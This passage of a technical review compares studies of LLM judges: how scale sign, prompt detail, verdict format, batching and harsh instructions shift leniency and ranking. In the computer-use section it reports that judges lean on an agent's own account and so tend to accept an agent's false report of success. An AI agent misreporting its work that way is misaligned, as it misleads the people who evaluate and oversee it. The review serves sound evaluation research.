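The two studies seem to disagree about whether a more detailed prompt helps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that longer prompts reduced the problem with the signed scale. Jo and colleagues found that adding a rubric changed the average sensitivity to sign, range or format by at most 0.007, which is 0.7 percentage points when sensitivity is measured as the share of texts that changed category.

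Vaugrante and Hagendorff give averages with and without the signed scale, so the toxicity bias on that scale alone can be estimated.

| Prompt | Bias on −3 to 3 | Average bias on the other three scales |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | about 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Both ends described, three examples | about 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Every value described, more examples, scoring principles and steps | about 0.15 | 0.11 |

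The longest prompt removed nearly all of the extra bias. Describing the two ends and adding three examples achieved much less.

The rubric used by Jo and colleagues divided toxicity into hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and described weak and strong evidence of each, but it did not explain what −2 or +1 means. The judge had to score each of these five dimensions on the same signed scale before giving a final score, so it could misread zero each time.

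Both of their prompts, with and without the rubric, told the judge to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, yet scores still shifted upwards on signed scales. This agrees with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that describing only the ends of the scale has limited benefit. Defining −5 as "not toxic" doesn't specify whether a slightly rude comment should get −3 or +1.

The results for format also suggest that labelling more of the scale helps. Changing the sign altered the category of 24.4% of texts on continuous scales but only 16.3% on ordinal scales, where the prompt also labelled levels between the ends and the middle. These figures are averages over all three tasks, and the ordinal format also restricted the judge to whole numbers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The two studies are compatible if explaining the numbers along the whole scale helps but explaining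 the criteria for toxicity does not. Neither study tested this directly by adding a description of every value and changing nothing else.

When Jo and colleagues raised three models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, the share of texts that changed category with the sign fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Averaging a judge's ratings over different scales is also an inefficient remedy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging over three scales reduced the toxicity bias by 25%, but by less than 5% when they left out the −3 to 3 scale, so most of the gain came from diluting that scale's scores.

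The simplest solution, which Jo and colleagues recommend, is to rate qualities that cannot be negative on a scale without negative numbers, where the lowest number means the quality is absent. Schwarz and colleagues gave survey researchers the same advice in 1991, and recommended using both negative and positive numbers for questions with two opposite poles.

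## Correct-or-incorrect verdicts

A judge that gives correct-or-incorrect verdicts has no midpoint to misread, but it still accepts wrong answers if its threshold for "correct" is too low. This leniency hardly changes a system's pass rate when the judge can compare each answer with a verified one, but can inflate it by tens of percentage points when the judge must decide on its own whether a task succeeded.

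### Sixty judges and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this format on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Each judge received the question, the answer and the verified solution, and returned "true" or "false". The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

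The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and none fell below 92.7%. The balance between false acceptances and false rejections varied much more. The basic prompt contained only a minimal instruction, and the short prompt added guidance and four examples. The long prompt had fourteen examples, a step-by-step procedure and a list of principles, one of which was that a single critical error makes the whole response false. The table pools the 20 designs that used each prompt. The numbers of false acceptances and false rejections are calculated from the published error counts and shares.

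| Prompt | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | False acceptances | False rejections | False acceptances as a share of errors | Pass rate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | 2.1 points |
| Short | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | 1.5 points |
| Long | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | 0.2 points |

The drop from 81.3% to 52.4% looks dramatic, but it concerns few verdicts. A judge with an accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the basic prompt's balance, about 17 of them are false acceptances and 4 are false rejections, so the judge passes 13 answers too many and overstates the pass rate by 2.2 percentage points. With the long prompt's balance, the split is 11 to 10 and the overstatement is 0.2 points. In general,

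overstatement = (1 − accuracy) × (2L − 1),

where L is the share of errors that are false acceptances. The same L of 0.813 would overstate the pass rate by 12.5 points if the judge's accuracy were only 80%.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of questions from a nationwide exam, shows that lopsided errors can do little harm when the judging task is easy. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official one, and the researchers could check 70,431 of its verdicts with fixed rules because the official answers were whole numbers. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. False acceptances made up 73% of the disagreements, close to the short prompt's share in the table, but the pass rate was only 0.3 percentage points too high.

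The long prompt brought the pass rate close to the reference mainly by adding false rejections, which nearly cancelled out the remaining false acceptances. It produced 150 more false rejections than the basic prompt and only 81 fewer false acceptances, so its individual verdicts were slightly less accurate.

### Labels from the judges' own votes

Some of the extra false rejections may not be errors at all. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, and settled only the remaining items by hand. The judges' own votes therefore decided 553 of the 600 labels:

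- *Full agreement, 429 items.* All designs gave the same verdict, so none could be wrong by this standard. If every judge accepted the same wrong answer, the experiment would count 60 correct verdicts.
- *Near agreement, 124 items.* At most six designs dissented, and each dissent counts as an error.
- *Ambiguous, 47 items.* A person decided the label.

The long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3% on the ambiguous items, which a person had labeled. It cut false acceptances there from 297 to 229, while false rejections rose from 62 to 87. On the near-agreement items, whose labels came from the judges' vote, the prompt lowered accuracy because it cut false acceptances only from 33 to 20 and raised false rejections from 14 to 139.

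One possible reason is that the long prompt also changed the criterion by requiring the judge to check that the reasoning behind a matching answer was sound. A response that reaches the right result through a faulty argument should fail under this rule but could pass under the basic prompt. Two thirds of the votes that set the labels came from designs with the shorter prompts. Human labels for the 124 near-agreement items would show how many of the 139 rejections were justified. The 96.5% accuracy also calls for caution, since it partly measures how well the judges agree with one another.

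### Differences between models

The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. On the near-agreement items, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances, while none of the errors by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra or gpt-oss-120b were. These extremes rest on few errors. GPT-5.5 made only 5 in 744 verdicts on these items, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27.

The counts over all 600 items are large enough to estimate how much each judge's errors change the measured pass rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 208 false acceptances and 6 false rejections in 3,600 verdicts, which overstates the pass rate by 5.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 65 false acceptances and 93 false rejections, which understates it by 0.8 points. Switching from one judge to the other would change the measured pass rate by more than 6 points, about three times as much as switching from the basic prompt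 to the long one.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash, the judge, may favour answers from a model by the same developer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers it rated. They used no answers from other developers' models, so the judge may instead be lenient towards answers from any model.

The longer prompt made nine of the ten models stricter. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, whose share of false acceptances barely changed, from 73.9% to 75.0%. Reasoning effort made little difference on average. False acceptances were 69.2% of errors at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one, with almost identical accuracy. The effect was larger for at least one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which made 11 false rejections at the default setting and 28 at the low one.

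### An early finding of leniency

In 2024, *Judging the Judges* reported that LLM judges tended to be lenient, also on a task where they saw the correct answers. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges marked each answer with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". People found the task easy, and individual annotators agreed with the majority verdict of three annotators on 98.5% of answers.

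The researchers described each judge with two numbers, P_c and P₊. The judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise, its verdict does not depend on the truth and is "correct" with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge leans towards acceptance in these cases. Overall, the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − P_c)P₊ and rejects a right one with probability (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊). The estimates of P₊ were 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3-70B and 0.99 for Llama-2-70B. JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging, was an exception at 0.19.

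The same paper also found that the judges closest to humans tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. This is compatible with the lenient tendency if most of the answers are right. The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo imply that it accepts 9% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, it should make about 3.2 false rejections and 1.8 false acceptances. Under this statistical model, false rejections are more numerous whenever the share of right answers exceeds P₊. Llama-3-70B's P₊ is high enough to make that condition hard to meet, so the mix of answers may not fully explain the finding.

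Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were incomplete rather than absurd. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it 98% of the time. When an answer was underspecified, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it only 34% of the time, and Llama-3-70B only 23%. With only two verdicts available, the judges had to mark such answers either correct or incorrect, and they usually chose "correct".

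### Judging whether a task succeeded

Incomplete work is also the main difficulty in judging computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop to carry out a request. The judge has no answer key, so it has to read a record of what the agent did and decide whether the request was fulfilled. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such records, each with up to 100 steps. Three people labelled every record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. By these labels, 43% of the runs had succeeded.

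Across 27 judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The data contained 1.3 failed runs for every successful one, which accounts for little of the imbalance.

*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in judges of charts. In one task, the judge saw a chart before and after a requested edit and had to accept or reject the edit. An edit was acceptable if it made the requested change and left everything else intact. Five experts had labelled 163 of the 335 edits acceptable and 172 unacceptable. The next table gives results for both tasks. Its last column is calculated from the sensitivity, the specificity and the true share of successes.

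| Judge | Task | Sensitivity | Specificity | True successes | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 91.1% | 88.9% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Computer use | 80.9% | 87.2% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Computer use | 96.8% | 69.0% | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Computer use | 99.8% | 46.3% | 43% | 74% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Chart editing | 95.1% | 64.0% | 49% | 65% |
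| GPT-5.2 | Chart editing | 90.7% | 69.6% | 49% | 60% |
| Seed1.6-VL | Chart editing | 65.6% | 75.6% | 49% | 44% |

Qwen3-VL-30B overstates the agents' success rate by 30 percentage points, while a typical judge with the basic prompt overstates the rate on exam answers by about 2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects about one successful run in five and accepts one failed run in eight, and it comes close to the true rate only because these errors almost cancel.

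Sun and colleagues traced much of the leniency to the agent's account of its work. The judges received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Changing which screenshots they received altered 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same prompt with some randomness. Removing the text altered 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The text is useful evidence, but a judge that relies on it will tend to accept an agent's false report of success.

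This matters more in harder cases. Sun and colleagues selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones that had divided the annotators, and included many failures that looked like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69.7% of the failures in this set, while Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%. Because the researchers chose runs that were likely to mislead judges, these figures don't measure the judges' ordinary error rates.

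Not all weak judges are lenient. In a second chart task, judges decided whether one chart faithfully reproduced another. DeepSeek-VL accepted every chart, while Molmo rejected every one. Reasoning could also change a judge's leniency substantially. When MiMo-VL-SFT reasoned before answering, it accepted 79% of the good reproductions and rejected 67% of the bad ones. Without reasoning, it accepted 4% of the good ones and rejected 99% of the bad ones. Reasoning effort had only a small effect on the grading of exam answers, but switching reasoning off entirely is a bigger change than reducing it, and the chart judges had more to work out.

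### Ways to make verdicts stricter

LLM judges can be lenient even when told to be strict. The prompts in *ChartJudgeBench* described the judge as a strict quality inspector and required a chart to pass every criterion, but the 26 judges still accepted 58% of the unacceptable edits on average.

Adding four worked examples to the chart-editing prompt helped the best judges most.

| Judge | Specificity without examples | Specificity with four examples |
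|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 32.0% |

Wu and colleagues do not report sensitivity, the share of good edits accepted, for judges given examples, so the gains could come from better discrimination or from a general reluctance to accept. If Gemini-3-Pro still accepted 95.1% of good edits, it would overstate the success rate by about 6 percentage points instead of 16. If its sensitivity had dropped to about 83%, the overstatement would vanish, but only because the judge now rejected one good edit in six. This is worth checking because, in the exam experiment, much of the long prompt's added strictness came from rejecting more answers that counted as correct.

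Weak judges may not benefit from longer instructions. *Judging the Judges* compared four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens, the longer ones with guidelines and examples. With longer prompts, agreement with people rose slightly for the three best judges and fell for the others, perhaps because the weaker judges could not follow so many instructions at once.

An analyst can also move the cut point directly by accepting an answer only when the probability the judge assigns to "yes" is above a chosen threshold. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studied the use of LLM judges to train other models, found that judges accepted 62% to 87% of all answers and 18% to 55% of wrong ones at the default threshold. Reducing acceptance to 35% required thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 for the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges. At that point, most of the answers a judge rejected were ones it still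 rated as more likely correct than not. A stricter prompt, which told the judge to answer "yes" only if it was certain the answer was fully correct, did not give the same control.

Such extreme thresholds are necessary because judges put nearly all the probability on one verdict. They also make the method risky, because if a judge is as confident about its false acceptances as about its true ones, a higher threshold removes good answers along with bad ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the average confidence of four small open models that judged search results exceeded 95% for both right and wrong yes/no verdicts.

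Another remedy, training the judge, takes more resources. Sun and colleagues trained two judges on about 100,000 examples, with one stage aimed at failed runs that look successful. The larger judge, with 35 billion parameters, reached a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 86.2%. At those rates, the measured success rate would be about 45%, compared with a true rate of 43%. This judge catches far more failures than most untrained open models, but it also rejects more successful runs.

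### A verdict and a grade for the same item

Testing whether a yes/no format is itself more lenient than a graded one requires giving the same judge the same items in both formats. Yu and colleagues did this with passages that a search system might return for a query. In one format, the judge chose between "non-relevant" and "relevant". In the other, it chose among "non-relevant" (0), "related" (1), "highly relevant" (2) and "perfectly relevant" (3). Human assessors had used the same four levels, and by the dataset's convention, a passage counts as relevant at level 2 or above.

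At this cut-off, the yes/no format was more lenient. The judges wrongly accepted a larger share of passages when they answered "relevant" or "non-relevant" than when they gave a grade that the researchers converted to one of those labels. Yu and colleagues don't report the size of the difference. A possible explanation, based on the cut-point model, is that the grade "related" fits passages that are on topic but don't answer the query, and this grade counts as a rejection. Without that option, the judges must choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", and they seem to choose "relevant" too often.

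A different cut-off could reverse the result. The judges often gave non-relevant passages a grade of 1 or 2, and a cut-off at level 1 would count all of these as relevant. Without a cut-off, the comparison depends on the judge. The next table gives the average difference from the human labels, as a share of each scale's width, for the two years of test queries.

| Judge | 2019, yes/no | 2019, four levels | 2020, yes/no | 2020, four levels |
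|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.341 | +0.245 | +0.431 | +0.298 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.077 | +0.188 | +0.124 | +0.230 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.141 | +0.186 | +0.180 | +0.215 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +0.145 | +0.153 | +0.206 | +0.172 |

Every judge was lenient in both formats. The bias was larger in the graded format in five of the eight comparisons, but Gemma-3-4B was clearly more lenient in the binary format. Yu and colleagues conclude that overrating is less pronounced in the binary format, but they base this on the share of passages given too high a label, which was 19% to 45% with two levels and 45% to 67% with four. A judge has more chances to rate a passage one step too high on a four-level scale, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

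The wording of the verdict probably matters as much as the number of options. Feng and colleagues' yes/no prompt, which explicitly told the judge to fail partly correct answers, was stricter than their format with five described options. The labels "relevant" and "non-relevant" don't specify how to classify a passage that is merely related, and the small models in the search experiment tended to label such passages relevant.

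## Chief executives rated on a five-level scale

A list of described options can include low grades that the judge hardly ever gives. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. It gave none of them the lowest of five grades, and when asked to identify the bottom fifth, it named only one executive.

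Each prompt named one executive and their company and asked for a rating of the executive's performance in 2024. It listed the grades from 5 ("Outstanding / Exceptional") down to 1 ("Unsatisfactory") and gave no information about the company's results. The table compares the ratings of 501 executives with two of the ten sets of human ratings that Rilke and Sliwka took from earlier research.

| Grade | GPT-5-mini on chief executives | A multinational's US managers | Executives at large US companies |
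|---|---|---|---|
| 5, outstanding | 2.2% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 4, exceeds expectations | 36.8% | 32.8% | 46% |
| 3, meets expectations | 60.6% | 64.0% | 31% |
| 2, needs improvement | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1, unsatisfactory | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

In all ten human sets, at most 9% of staff received one of the two lowest grades. The share who received the middle grade varied much more, from 17% to 81%.

Managers may avoid low grades because they care about the people they rate. Rilke and Sliwka describe a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel in which a supervisor weighs accuracy against favouritism. A 2024 experiment by David Kusterer and Dirk Sliwka supports the idea. Online workers each typed out ten pages of text from hard-to-read images, and supervisors rated each worker after seeing the result for one page. For the same result, ratings were 9.7 points higher out of 100 when the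 ratings determined the worker's bonus.

Some companies respond by requiring or recommending a certain share of staff in each grade. A strict quota puts people in the bottom grade even if nobody's work is poor. A 2025 study by Brittany Bond links forced ranking at a multinational to underrecognition and loss of talent. A milder response is to have supervisors compare several people directly. Psychologists have found that these ratings are more spread out and more accurate than ratings of one person at a time.

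### Asking for the bottom fifth

The labelled grades cannot prove that GPT-5-mini was too generous, because "meets expectations" has no fixed meaning. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which the model had to give a 5 to executives in the top 20% of the S&P 500, a 4 to those in the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the bottom 20%. Since the model rated the whole index, correct ratings would put a fifth of the executives in each grade and average 3.

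The average rose from 3.41 with the labelled grades to 3.57 (from 0.60 to 0.64 after normalization). Only 0.2% of executives received a 1.

The prompt set no quota, however, and the model rated each executive separately, without access to its earlier ratings. An analyst could impose a quota afterwards by giving a 1 to the 100 executives with the lowest ratings, but only 18 were rated below 3. The other 82 would have to come from the 247 tied at 3, and the ratings give no basis for choosing among them.

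Rilke and Sliwka used the same scale in two other settings. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated 540 applications for entry-level jobs, which it had earlier been instructed to write at five quality levels. In the second, it rated 260 workers from the typing experiment and saw each worker's result on one page with the average and spread for all workers. The application shares in the next table come from adding up the paper's cross-tabulations.

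| Grade | Executives, one per prompt | Applications, one per prompt | Applications, five per prompt | Typing workers, one per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, top fifth | 13.5% | 28.5% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 49.3% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 9.1% | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| 1, bottom fifth | 0.2% | 10.0% | 18.6% | 22.3% |

The request for fifths thus worked well for the typing workers and partly for the applications, but it failed for the executives.

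### Several people in one prompt

Rating executives in groups of three or five spread the grades out more on both scales but also made them more generous. In groups of five, the average rose from 3.41 to 3.62 with the labelled grades and from 3.57 to 3.68 with fifths. Even then, only four executives (0.8%) were rated in the bottom fifth. In the published group prompt, the scale also runs from 1 to 5 instead of 5 to 1, so the order of the options may have contributed to the change.

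For job applications, joint rating lowered the average. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that joint rating corrects whichever distortion is stronger. For executives, too many ratings sat at the midpoint, and for applications, the ratings were too generous. The spread of the grades fits this explanation in both cases, but the executives' average on the scale of fifths does not, because it was already too high and joint rating moved it further from 3.

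The next table compares the grades with the quality level each application was written to meet, to check whether joint rating helps the judge tell good work from bad. The correlations are calculated from the published cross-tabulations.

| Scale and applications per prompt | Average grade | Average distance from assigned level | Correlation with assigned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled grades, one | 3.71 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
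| Labelled grades, five | 3.45 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Fifths, one | 3.68 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Fifths, five | 3.19 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Joint rating made the judge less lenient and brought its grades closer to the assigned levels, but the judge did not get better at sorting the applications. The correlation did not improve, and on the scale of fifths it fell.

A possible reason is that the judge spreads its grades within each group. If the five quality levels are equally common, a random group of five contains one application of each level only 3.8% of the time, so a judge that gave out one of each grade in every group would misgrade many applications while matching the requested distribution exactly. In groups of five, about 12% of the applications written for the bottom fifth received the middle grade or better, compared with 4.5% when the judge graded them one at a time.

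The assigned levels are an imperfect reference because they record the quality the writing model was told to produce, rather than the quality of the result. The published instructions also label the second-best level the "second-worst quality tier", apparently by mistake.

In larger groups, a verdict can depend heavily on the other items in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge items in batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of verdicts on harmful comments and short exam answers, while trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Batching had little effect on accuracy, with AUROC differing from that of single-item judging by at most 0.033, but it sometimes had a much larger effect on leniency. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them singly and 31% in batches,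 while Qwen3-4B went from 58% to 60%.

Judging one item on several criteria at once can cause similar problems. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that this batching raised the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-3B and lowered its specificity, making it more lenient. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. Sunkavalli found that when a judge gives all of an essay's sub-scores in one call, they tend to reflect a general impression of the essay. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and using a separate call for each criterion halved it.

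### Copied habits or missing grounds

Rilke and Sliwka think that GPT-5-mini rates leniently because it learned from human writing, which tends to describe leaders favourably and avoid harsh judgements. But the model also had little basis for a low rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a knowledge cutoff of May 31, 2024, so the training data covered at most five months of the year being rated, and the prompt included no information about performance.

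With so little information, a middling grade can be the most sensible choice. The typing experiment shows why. When GPT-5-mini had to estimate a worker's percentage of correct answers over all ten pages, its ratings closely followed the rule

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page it saw.

A worker with 30% correct on that page received a rating of about 36, and one with 80% received about 62. Both ratings are closer to the overall average of 42.5 than the page results are. These ratings are close to the best possible estimates, because a very good or bad page result is partly luck.

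Missing information could therefore explain why few executives received extreme grades. It does not by itself explain why 47% were rated above the middle and under 4% below it, since uncertainty should pull high and low ratings towards the centre alike. The training text could have caused this imbalance by teaching the model how people give grades, or by containing mostly favourable accounts of these executives, which the model then used as evidence.

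The model does not avoid the lowest grade in every task. It put 22.3% of the typing workers in the bottom fifth, and with the labelled grades it rated 7.7% of them "unsatisfactory". Its ratings were also the same whether or not they determined a bonus, unlike the human supervisors' ratings. However, the workers were anonymous and had a clear performance standard, while the executives were named public figures. A learned habit of avoiding the lowest grade might appear only without such a standard.

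The resemblance between LLM and human ratings is weak evidence that LLMs copy humans, because human rating distributions vary so much. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B kept its essay scores close to the average while human graders used the full range, so clustering near the middle need not come from imitating people who grade the same kind of work.

Rilke and Sliwka show that GPT-5-mini was too generous on the scale of fifths, but their evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Better tests would give the model each company's 2024 results or hide the executives' names. The study did neither, and it did not compare the ratings with company performance.

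### Telling the judge to be harsh

A simpler remedy is to ask the judge to be strict. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Overton at the University of Idaho, reports a small test of this with one judge, GPT-OSS 120B. The judge rated four models' explanations of how they had classified the sentiment of 400 texts. For each of nine criteria, it chose among five described options, such as "minimal logical flow between sentences". The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, and Overton added three instructions to be a harsh critic or a "harsh but fair" evaluator.

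The table gives average ratings out of 5, calculated from the published results. The last two columns leave out coherence, on which the judge became unusually harsh towards its own model's explanations.

| Model rated | Original prompt | Harsh prompt | Original, without coherence | Harsh, without coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 4.55 | 4.39 | 4.51 | 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.55 | 4.30 | 4.51 | 4.38 |
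| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 | 4.49 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.34 | 4.48 | 4.35 |

Overton found that the harsh prompt produced a wider spread of ratings. But apart from coherence, all four models lost 0.12 or 0.13 points and kept the same order, so the prompt mainly lowered scores by about the same amount. On coherence, GPT-OSS fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the others lost at most 0.53. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the judge found real flaws or was too harsh, or whether the wider spread reflects better discrimination or more noise.

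*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) also found that changing the judge's prompt changed the level of scores for mathematical solutions but barely changed their order, with rank correlations above 0.9.

Telling a judge to be harsh can also do serious damage. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested such instructions on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. Two people had marked every submission. The strict prompt told the judge to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and give no partial credit if the task did not run correctly.

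On the computer vision exam, the strict prompt increased the average error of all 17 open-weight models. Three of them gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5 did better, but its average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks out of 35. The two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average.

The rules about withholding credit caused most of the increase in error. In the three models tested, telling the judge to be harsh without those rules changed the error by less than two marks.

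On the machine learning exam, the same strict prompt made seven of the 17 models more accurate. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so stricter marking offset part of their bias. A lenient prompt also had mixed effects on GPT-5.4. It reduced the error from 4.69 to 2.69 marks on the computer vision exam, where the model had been too strict, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the machine learning exam. Whether a strict or lenient prompt helps therefore depends on the judge's existing bias on that task.

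*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that, among 12 models, those that received higher scores from their peers tended to give lower scores themselves. The paper cautions that this does not mean the stricter judges are more accurate.

Training on human marks reduced the judges' sensitivity to such instructions. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. Harsh prompts then changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks, compared with up to 20 marks before training.

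## Five formats for selecting training data

A developer who uses an LLM judge to filter training data cares more about the order of the answers than their average score. A format that makes the judge more lenient or stricter does no harm if it keeps that order, but a format can also lose part of it. For example, a judge that can only accept or reject gives thousands of answers the same score, and the developer then has to pick among them at random. Gondara and colleagues measured how well five formats preserve the order, then trained models on the answers selected with each.

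They took 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 has scored the answers. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored every response in each format:

- *Accept/reject.* The judge says whether the response is of acceptable quality.
- *1–5.* The judge gives a whole number, with labels from "very poor" to "excellent".
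- *0–100.* The judge gives a number between 0 (unusable) and 100 (flawless).
- *Anchor.* The judge compares the response with a fixed, fairly good response to the same prompt and picks one of five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better".
- *Tournament.* The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt with the same five verdicts, and each response's score is its average result.

### Ties and effective levels

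The tie probability is the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same score. If a judge gives score i to a share pᵢ of the responses, then

tie probability = Σ pᵢ², and effective levels = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The effective number of levels is the number of equally used levels that would produce the same tie probability. A judge that gives its four scores to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of responses respectively has a tie probability of 0.30 and 3.3 effective levels. Neither measure depends on leniency. For example, a judge that accepts 70% of responses and one that accepts 30% both have a tie probability of 0.58.

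The table shows the range across the three judges.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Anchor | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale but is worth only about two to three times as many. Each judge used just 33 to 37 of the 101 values and strongly favoured multiples of five. DeepSeek gave 70% of responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. (The wider estimate of 7 to 12 levels for this scale includes a related measure, based on Shannon entropy, that gives less weight to the most common scores.)

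Counting distinct values would overstate the resolution, because a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears 3,791 times. The count also depends on sample size. In a random third of the responses, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to about 28, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

DeepSeek's tie probability of 0.50 under accept/reject implies that it accepted about half of the responses. If a prompt has four responses and each has an even chance of acceptance, exactly one is accepted a quarter of the time. Otherwise, several are accepted or none is, so there is a tie at the top and the developer keeps one of the tied responses at random.

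Across the 15 combinations of judge and format, the format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability and 99% of the variation in the number of distinct values. The judge explained less than 0.5% of either. Gondara and colleagues note that this follows partly from the scales themselves, since a scale with K levels has a tie probability of at least 1/K. After they subtracted that minimum, the format explained 54% of the variation in tie probability, and 41% came from neither the format nor the judge alone. The format limits how finely a judge can score, but how much of the available scale a judge uses depends on the combination of judge and format.

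### How tau-b overstates coarse formats

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, C, and subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, D. Two versions differ in how they treat ties:

tau-a = (C − D) / n₀

tau-b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)).

Here n₀ is the number of pairs, n₁ the number that the judge ties, and n₂ the number that the reference ties.

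Gondara and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference ranks a above b and b above c, while the judge accepts a and b and rejects c. The judge agrees with the reference on two pairs and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82, because the tie makes the denominator smaller. Tau-b therefore penalizes the judge less than tau-a does for not separating a from b. But a developer who wants the best response still has to choose between a and b at random, and will pick a only half the time.

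Suppose another judge always puts c last and orders a and b correctly 60% of the time, with no ties. It picks the best response more often than the coin toss. Its average is 0.73 on both measures, which is higher than the accept/reject judge's tau-a but lower than its tau-b. To match the accept/reject judge on tau-b, it would have to order a and b correctly about 72% of the time.

The same reversal appears in the real scores. The next table compares DeepSeek's scores with GPT-4's within each prompt. The last column shows how often DeepSeek's top-scored response was also one of those GPT-4 rated highest. A random choice would be one of them 35.7% of the time.

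| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top choice agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 0.55 | 0.22 | 50.5% |
| 1–5 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 60.7% |
| Anchor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54.4% |

Accept/reject has the highest tau-b but the lowest tau-a, and it is the worst at picking the top response. GPT-4 is also an LLM judge, so these figures measure agreement between judges rather than accuracy.

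### Slot bias in comparisons

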